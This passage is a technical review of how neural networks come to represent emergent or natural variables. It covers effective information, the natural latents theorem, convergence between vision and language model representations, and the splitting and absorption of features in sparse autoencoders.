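In *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory* (2020), Marrow, Michaud and Hoel measured the effective information between neighbouring layers during training. They replaced the activity of one layer with random noise, sorted the resulting values into bins and calculated the mutual information with the next layer. Effective information changed most when the loss was falling fastest, and was generally flat once the networks had begun to overfit. Layers that the task did not need changed very little.

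These networks were tiny even for 2020. One sorted irises into three species, and the other recognised the digits 0 to 4 in 25-pixel images, using two hidden layers of six units. The method is hard to extend to larger networks. With eight bins per unit, a layer of six units has 262,144 joint states, and one of 500 units has more than 10^451. Marrow and colleagues suggested that the changes they saw might help networks generalise, but did not test this. They also compared layers rather than levels of description, so their results do not show whether the networks formed macro-variables.

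In *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used effective information as a training goal. Their system, NIS+, has an encoder that turns a detailed state into a few macro-variables, a network that predicts the next values of those variables, and a decoder that turns the prediction back into a detailed state. Maximising effective information alone could produce macro-variables that behave very regularly but carry little information about the original system. NIS+ therefore maximises it only among solutions that predict the detailed state to within a set error.

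In practice, the researchers give more weight to examples with rare macro-states, to imitate setting every macro-state equally often. They also train a network to predict the present macro-variables from those at the next step. This is easier when different states have led to different outcomes, which is one of the things that raise effective information.

One test used a standard epidemic model. The macro-variables were the proportions of people susceptible and infected, and the data contained two noisy copies of each. NIS+ predicted ten steps ahead better than the alternatives, including a version that did not maximise effective information. Its advantage grew when the training data left out every case with at most a third of the population susceptible. This is encouraging evidence that maximising effective information can help under distribution shift. However, other architectures did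 worse even with the same reweighting and backward prediction, so the design of the encoder and decoder also mattered. The test was also a favourable case for a method that looks for macro-variables, because the researchers had created the detailed data by adding noise to the right ones.

### When a representation becomes emergent

In *Invariance before structure*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) tracked whether a network's representation became a better predictor of itself during training than its units were, using Ψ with a correction for redundancy. They also tracked whether networks with different settings developed equally informative representations.

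The network had 500 units with fixed random connections. The units fed a trainable layer of ten numbers, and a linear readout predicted the next input from those ten numbers. The inputs came from chaotic systems with three underlying variables, such as the Lorenz equations. The researchers mixed the three variables into ten input values. They defined the representation V as the three directions in which the trainable layer varied most. Each experiment used 100 combinations of settings, such as the strength of the input and how quickly the units' activity faded.

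Their measure of independence from the settings is, in simplified form,

Λ = 1 − I(θ; F(V)) / I(θ; F(X))

θ is the settings, F(V) is how much information the representation contains about the three true variables, and F(X) is a summary of the 500 units' activity. Λ is 1 if F(V) contains no information about the settings, and 0 if it contains as much as the units' activity does.

Λ rose from about 0.78 to 0.96 over 100 epochs (passes through the training data), with half of that rise complete by about epoch 8. Ψ fell until about epoch 10, then rose for the rest of training, with half of that rise complete by about epoch 40. The network's prediction error fell throughout, so the dip in Ψ was not visible in the error. Λ also reached its halfway point before Ψ on systems that the network had not seen in training.

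In two control experiments, Rajpal and Goodman trained the network to predict either the same sequence in a scrambled order or a different sequence, so the input was no longer connected to what came next. Λ still rose to about 0.85, and Ψ still dipped but did not recover. Almost half of the rise in Λ therefore did not depend on learning how the systems behave. The rest of the rise in Λ, and the recovery of Ψ, appeared only when there was something to learn. By the end of training in the main experiment, Ψ was about 115 nats (166 bits) higher relative to its starting point than in the controls.

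The 32-epoch gap is specific to this set-up. Ψ was still rising when training stopped, so longer training would probably have moved its halfway point later. Ψ was negative throughout, as expected with 500 units and a correction for only part of the redundancy. The experiment therefore shows a relative increase in Ψ but does not prove that the representation was emergent by the criterion of Rosas and colleagues. The mutual information estimates capture only linear relationships, and the trend in Ψ depends on how often the data are sampled.

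Researchers can calculate Λ only when they know the true variables. It compares how much each representation reveals about those variables, so two networks could look alike while missing different information about them. The 500 units also never changed during training, so the order might be different in an ordinary deep network, where training adjusts every layer.

An earlier study of the same kind of network, *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), connects Ψ with generalisation. Without the ten-number layer, the network learned its training data but failed on new mixtures of the same variables and on new systems. Among networks with the layer, those whose representations better predicted their own future made smaller errors. For a given level of self-prediction, errors were also smaller when individual units carried less information about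 that future. These are correlations, and Rajpal and Goodman say it is unclear whether a network needs an emergent representation to generalise.

### The information bottleneck

The information bottleneck is an older way to define a good summary. For an input X, an answer Y and a representation T, it minimises

I(X; T) − β I(T; Y)

The first term penalizes information kept about the input, and the second rewards information about the answer. β sets the weight of the second term relative to the first.

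In the original four-state system, let X be the present state and Y the next, with all states equally likely. Keeping the exact state takes 2 bits and provides 0.81 bits of information about the next state. Keeping only the group takes 0.81 bits and provides the same amount of information. Merging the three states is therefore better for any value of β. The advantage comes from using fewer bits, and the coarse description does not need to contain any extra information.

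Supporters of the theory argued that networks first fit their training data and then compress their representations, and that this compression helps them generalise. Critics have disputed both claims. Rajpal and Goodman cite work showing that networks can generalise without compressing their inputs. *Uncovering Neural Learning Dynamics Through Latent Mutual Information* finds that compression appears only with certain architectures and activation functions (the rules that turn a unit's input into its output).

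The measurement method may explain some of the disagreement. Researchers often estimate mutual information by sorting activity into bins. If a unit's output cannot exceed 1, many strong inputs produce values just below 1 that fall into the same bin, which looks like compression. A unit whose output has no upper limit can keep those inputs in separate bins. Marrow and colleagues add that mutual information is hard to estimate in larger networks.

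Even a perfect bottleneck would not guarantee the right level of description, because both terms depend on the data used to calculate them. In the two-cue example, a bottleneck with room for only one cue would keep texture, which the training loss also favors.

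## Whether there is one right level

An information bottleneck keeps whatever helps predict a chosen target, so a different target can require a different summary. Some researchers still expect certain summaries to be useful for almost any purpose, in which case very different learners should arrive at them. Others doubt that a network contains any basic set of features. Another view is that the right level depends on the task.

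### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, calls the first view the natural abstraction hypothesis. LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* summarises it as the claim that the world "abstracts well", meaning that the information about a system that is relevant far away is usually much simpler than the system itself. A pedestrian needs to know a car's position and speed, for example, but not the state of its spark plugs. The hypothesis also holds that these simple summaries are the concepts people typically use, and that a wide variety of other minds will learn roughly the same ones. In slides for the Topos Institute, Wentworth argues that something like this must often be true for science to work as it does.

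Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn the idea into mathematics. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. For two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, a latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Mediation means the parts are independent once we know Λ. Redundancy means we can work out Λ from either part alone.

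Suppose a bag contains equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin and throws it 42 times. Let X₁ be the first 21 throws and X₂ the rest. Many heads in X₁ make heads in X₂ more likely, but only because they are evidence of which kind of coin it is. Once we know the kind, X₁ doesn't help us predict X₂, so the kind meets the first condition exactly. It very nearly meets the second, because guessing the kind from the majority face in either batch is wrong less than two times in a million. If the parts were single throws, the second condition would hold much less well, since a guess from one throw is wrong 10% of the time. Wentworth and Lorell similarly recommend grouping many observations into a few large batches.

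Temperature is another of their examples. Two separate regions of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, which we can estimate precisely from either region. The detailed states of the two regions are otherwise almost independent.

An emergent variable is not necessarily a natural latent. In the game with a hundred coins, the count of heads contains all the information in the present arrangement that helps predict the next one, so it meets the first condition. But we can estimate the present count from the next arrangement only to within about five, so the count fails the second condition.

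### What the translation theorem guarantees

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who model the same world with different latent variables. Both agents divide the world into the same two parts, X₁ and X₂, and make the same predictions about them. Each agent's latent variable accounts for all the dependence between the parts. They prove that if Alice's latent variable is natural, then Bob's latent variable determines it, whichever one he uses.

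The proof works because Bob's latent must contain everything the two parts have in common. That includes Alice's latent, since she can work it out from either part alone. The converse also holds. Bob could use the complete list of throws from either batch as his latent. To guarantee a result for every choice Bob might make, Alice's latent must therefore be computable from each list alone, which is the redundancy condition.

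The result holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, a coin's chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1, and two batches of 1,000 throws usually have the same majority face. Seeing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority face in the other. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves an average of at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority face.

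But the theorem does not prove the natural abstraction hypothesis. Many systems have no interesting natural latent. Even when one exists, Bob may have no separate variable for it. If Bob stores the complete list of throws, Alice can compute the kind of coin from that list, even if Bob never has. Wentworth and Lorell suggest, as an intuition, that systems with limited bandwidth will tend to use natural latents. *Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 critique of this line of research, distinguishes the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from the claim that redundancy is the right mathematical description of them.

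The choice of parts also affects which variables are natural. Wentworth and Lorell point out that one can tell the colour of a bicycle from any small patch of it in a photograph. Small patches of a cat similarly show its fur but not its outline, so if the parts are patches of a photograph, texture meets the redundancy condition better than shape does. If the parts are a photograph and a line drawing of the same cat, only the outline meets it. The theorem takes the division into parts as given, so it can't determine whether texture or shape is the more natural variable.

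### Whether separate models converge

Wentworth and Lorell cite *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that modern networks converge on similar representations. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances. Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different kinds of data are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. They relied partly on networks' bias toward simple solutions and on the argument that varied tasks leave few descriptions that work for all of them. They also argued that larger networks are more likely to find the best one.

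Huh and colleagues tested the idea on 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each image, they found the ten other images that a vision model represented most similarly. For its caption, they found the ten other captions that a language model represented most similarly. The alignment score is the average share of these neighbours that match:

score = (1/n) × Σᵢ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k

Here n is 1,024, k is 10, and Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the two sets of neighbours for item i. The maximum score is 1, and unrelated models would score about 0.01. Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16, which means that fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched on average. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a major difference.

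Later studies disagree about how much of the similarity is real. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) examined centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the whole pattern of similarities instead of only the nearest neighbours. Wider networks get higher CKA scores even if their representations are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best-matching pair of layers, which gives deeper networks more chances of a high score. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairs of images and captions and measuring how high the score could get by chance. After the correction, the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on which things are close together, but not on the distances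 between them.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that the correction itself can remove a trend when researchers apply it to the best-matching layers. When they compared fixed layers instead, CKA still changed with language-model size in the original direction. So it is still an open question whether the overall layout of representations is converging.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested how fine the agreement between models is. Ten nearest neighbours make up about 1% of a collection of 1,024 items, so a vision model and a language model may match simply because both put cars near cars. With 15 million candidates, both models can find much closer neighbours. For a photograph of a car, the vision model might choose another car in the same pose, while the language model chooses a caption about the same make of car. For one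 pair of models, the share of neighbours that matched fell from 13.5% to 0.8%, which is still thousands of times higher than chance. When Koepke and colleagues instead kept the number of neighbours at 1% of the collection, the share stayed stable.

Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop to the finer scale of comparison, which is compatible with this reading. Pairs of vision models, or of language models, kept much more of their agreement in the larger collections than vision-language pairs did, so the drop is not just a flaw in the measure. In a further test on ImageNet, longer captions stopped improving agreement between vision and language models after 100 to 250 words, and they still agreed much less than vision models did with one another.

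Natural latents offer one explanation. Suppose the two parts are a photograph and its caption. We can tell from either that there is a car, but perhaps only the photograph shows its pose. A natural latent would then include the car and leave out the pose, and models of images and text would agree on broad categories but not on finer detail. This is only an analogy, because the theorem assumes that both agents predict the same observations, and these models learned from different ones. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves a stronger result for networks that predict representations. If two kinds of data show the same world and the training pairs relate the same states of it, the two representations match up to a rotation. Ordinary captions omit too much to meet that condition fully.

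Whether alignment rises with ability is also uncertain. Koepke and colleagues found that, among recent language models, those with higher reasoning scores no longer aligned better with vision models. But *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that captions affect this result. Among 21 language models, the correlation between alignment and scores on a general knowledge test was 0.46 with Wikipedia's noisy captions and 0.66 with detailed ones written by people. It was still 0.59 after the researchers cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so length was not the main reason for the difference. With clean captions, alignment between vision and language models passed 0.3, compared with about 0.5 between models trained on the same kind of data.

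There is good evidence that vision and language models share coarse structure. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) adds that this structure reflects distinctions people make. But the shared structure could come from the data rather than the world, because people chose what to photograph and write about. Two models can also agree because they learned the same shortcut.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

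If each network had one basic set of features, researchers should be able to find it by taking the network's activity apart. A sparse autoencoder attempts this by rebuilding the activity from a large dictionary of features while using only a few at a time. For a vector of activity x, it computes

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The vector f records how active each feature is. The function σ keeps these values from being negative and makes most of them zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the network's activity that one feature contributes, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The matrices W and offsets b are adjustable numbers, which training sets by lowering

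loss = |x − x̂|² + λS(f)

where S(f) is a penalty for using many features and λ is its weight. (Some versions include another term, for instance to revive features that have stopped responding.) The researcher chooses the number of features and the strength of the penalty.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied this method to a single-layer language model and split 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Features also split as the dictionary grew. For example, one feature responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as text. In a larger dictionary, three features replaced it, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text.

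Splitting would be harmless if a large enough dictionary reached features that could not split further. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether this happens in GPT-2 small, using dictionaries of between 768 and 98,304 features. They added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. Some additions lowered the error because they supplied information the smaller dictionary had missed. Others raised it because they repeated information it already contained, so Leask and colleagues had to replace the old features with these new ones instead of adding them.

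Larger dictionaries also contained combinations. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features needs two of them to describe a blue square, one for blue and one for square. A dictionary with nine features can have one feature for each combination and use only one at a time. The penalty favours the nine-feature dictionary, although the extra features add no information.

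Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, and large ones contain features that are not basic. Leask and colleagues concluded that training larger dictionaries is unlikely to find a set of basic units, and recommended trying several sizes to see which suits the task. They were unsure whether basic units exist.

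### When one feature absorbs another

A dictionary can misrepresent a hierarchy even if it is the right size. Chanin and colleagues called one such failure feature absorption. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes it as a general feature developing "blind spots" because more specialised features activate in its place in some cases. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) explains that activating the general and specific features together can increase the penalty.

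Suppose a network represents most dogs by a direction d and poodles by d + p, where p is perpendicular to d. A dictionary with the features d and p matches the hierarchy, but uses both features to represent a poodle. A dictionary with the features d and d + p reconstructs every dog equally well and uses only one feature for a poodle. If the penalty is λ for each active feature, the second dictionary's penalty is λ lower on every poodle. But its "dog" feature doesn't activate on poodles, so a researcher who used it to detect dogs would miss them.

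The reverse can also happen. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, considered a general concept such as fruit and specific ones such as apple, banana and pear. With k specific concepts active at once, a single shared feature becomes cheaper than k separate ones when λ exceeds

λ_c = α² × k / (k − 1)

where α is the size of the part that distinguishes each specific concept. The formula follows from balancing the costs. Using one feature instead of k saves λ(k − 1) in penalties but leaves an error of kα². For three fruits and α = 0.5, the switch comes at λ = 0.375. In simulations, the formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 settings tested. A researcher who raises λ past this point will therefore find "fruit" where another finds apples, bananas and pears, even though the network is the same.

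In 2025, Bussmann and colleagues proposed nested dictionaries, which they named after Matryoshka dolls, to address these problems. The first few features must reconstruct the activity by themselves, then a larger set that includes them must do so, and so on. In the poodle example, if the first set has only one feature, it must respond to all dogs, including poodles. The larger set can then add p for what is special about poodles. This encourages general features to stay general, but the researcher still chooses the size of each set.

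*C²R* (2026) attributes both splitting and absorption to penalties that are computed on one input at a time, so the dictionary isn't trained to describe related inputs consistently. Adding a term for consistency across inputs reduced both problems without making reconstruction worse. Some of the splitting and absorption therefore comes from the sparse autoencoder's loss rather than from the network under study.

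For this reason, splitting and absorption are weak evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis. They concern the level at which a network is best described, while the hypothesis is mainly about the world and the concepts learners form of it. A network could track temperature perfectly while a sparse autoencoder divided its activity into fifty features for narrow ranges of temperature. The results show that researchers can't determine the right level from a dictionary without another test, such as an intervention.

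### A different level for each task

The hundred-coin game shows why the right level might depend on the task. Someone betting on the next number of heads needs only the current count. Someone betting on whether the coin in the corner will turn over also needs to know which side it shows now. When there are 30 heads, that coin has a 70% chance of turning over if it shows heads and a 30% chance if it shows tails. Each description is right for its own bet, but a player who makes both bets needs the finer one.

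A summary that must serve an additional task can stay the same or become finer, but it can't become coarser without losing something an earlier task needed. This complicates the argument that more tasks will lead models to a single natural level, because varied tasks favour a coarse natural level only if most of them require the same few variables.

Several of the researchers already mentioned allow that the right level may depend partly on the task. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary to suit the task, and Huh and colleagues accept that systems built for one purpose may use efficient shortcuts and never converge. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity between models is not enough to establish what their representations are about, and calls for analyzing how a system uses its representations to perform a task.

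A robot may need two levels of description at once. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (Pan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller that learns a task from demonstrations without labels for its stages. The controller groups the robot's observations into a small set of symbols, then groups histories into phases such as reaching or grasping. Ideally, two histories belong to the same phase if they lead to the same behaviour whatever the robot observes next. The controller chooses a rough action based on the current phase and observation, and a second network corrects it using the detailed observation. If an insertion fails, the controller can return to an earlier phase and try again.

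With little training data, this controller outperformed leading single-network controllers by up to 27%. The phases help the robot plan, and the details help it place its gripper. Pan and colleagues built the two levels into the design, so the result is evidence that both are useful, but not that an unconstrained network would learn them.

Even if the right level of description depends on the task, some descriptions are better than others. Once the task is fixed, a summary either contains everything the task requires or leaves some of it out. Task dependence is also compatible with natural latents, since a variable shared by many distant parts of the world will probably be useful for many tasks. The two views differ over how often different tasks lead to the same variables.

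### An experiment to separate the three views

Researchers could compare the three views in a simulated world whose rules they know. They would train networks of different designs on different tasks in that world, then use dictionaries of several sizes to propose variables and interventions to test which ones each network uses. The views predict different results:

| What the researchers change | The world favours certain abstractions | Networks have no basic features | The right level depends on the task |
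|---|---|---|---|
| The task | The main variables stay the same | No stable set of variables to compare | The variables change to suit the task |
| The dictionary's size or penalty | The same variables keep reappearing | Different sets pass the interventions equally well | For each task, some sizes work better than others |
| The network's design or random seed | The main variables stay the same | The variables may change | The variables stay the same if the task does |

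The most informative step would be to train networks on different tasks, including some that do not require the supposed natural variables. If networks trained on those tasks still used the variables, this would be strong evidence for natural abstractions. If networks used the variables only when a task required them, the results would be better explained by the view that the right level depends on the task.

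Some existing experiments cover parts of this design. Rajpal and Goodman found that networks with different settings came to represent the underlying variables about equally well, but all the networks had the same kind of task. Liu and colleagues' orbit models are harder to classify, because the description a model encoded best changed with the number of positions it was given, even though the world and the task stayed the same.
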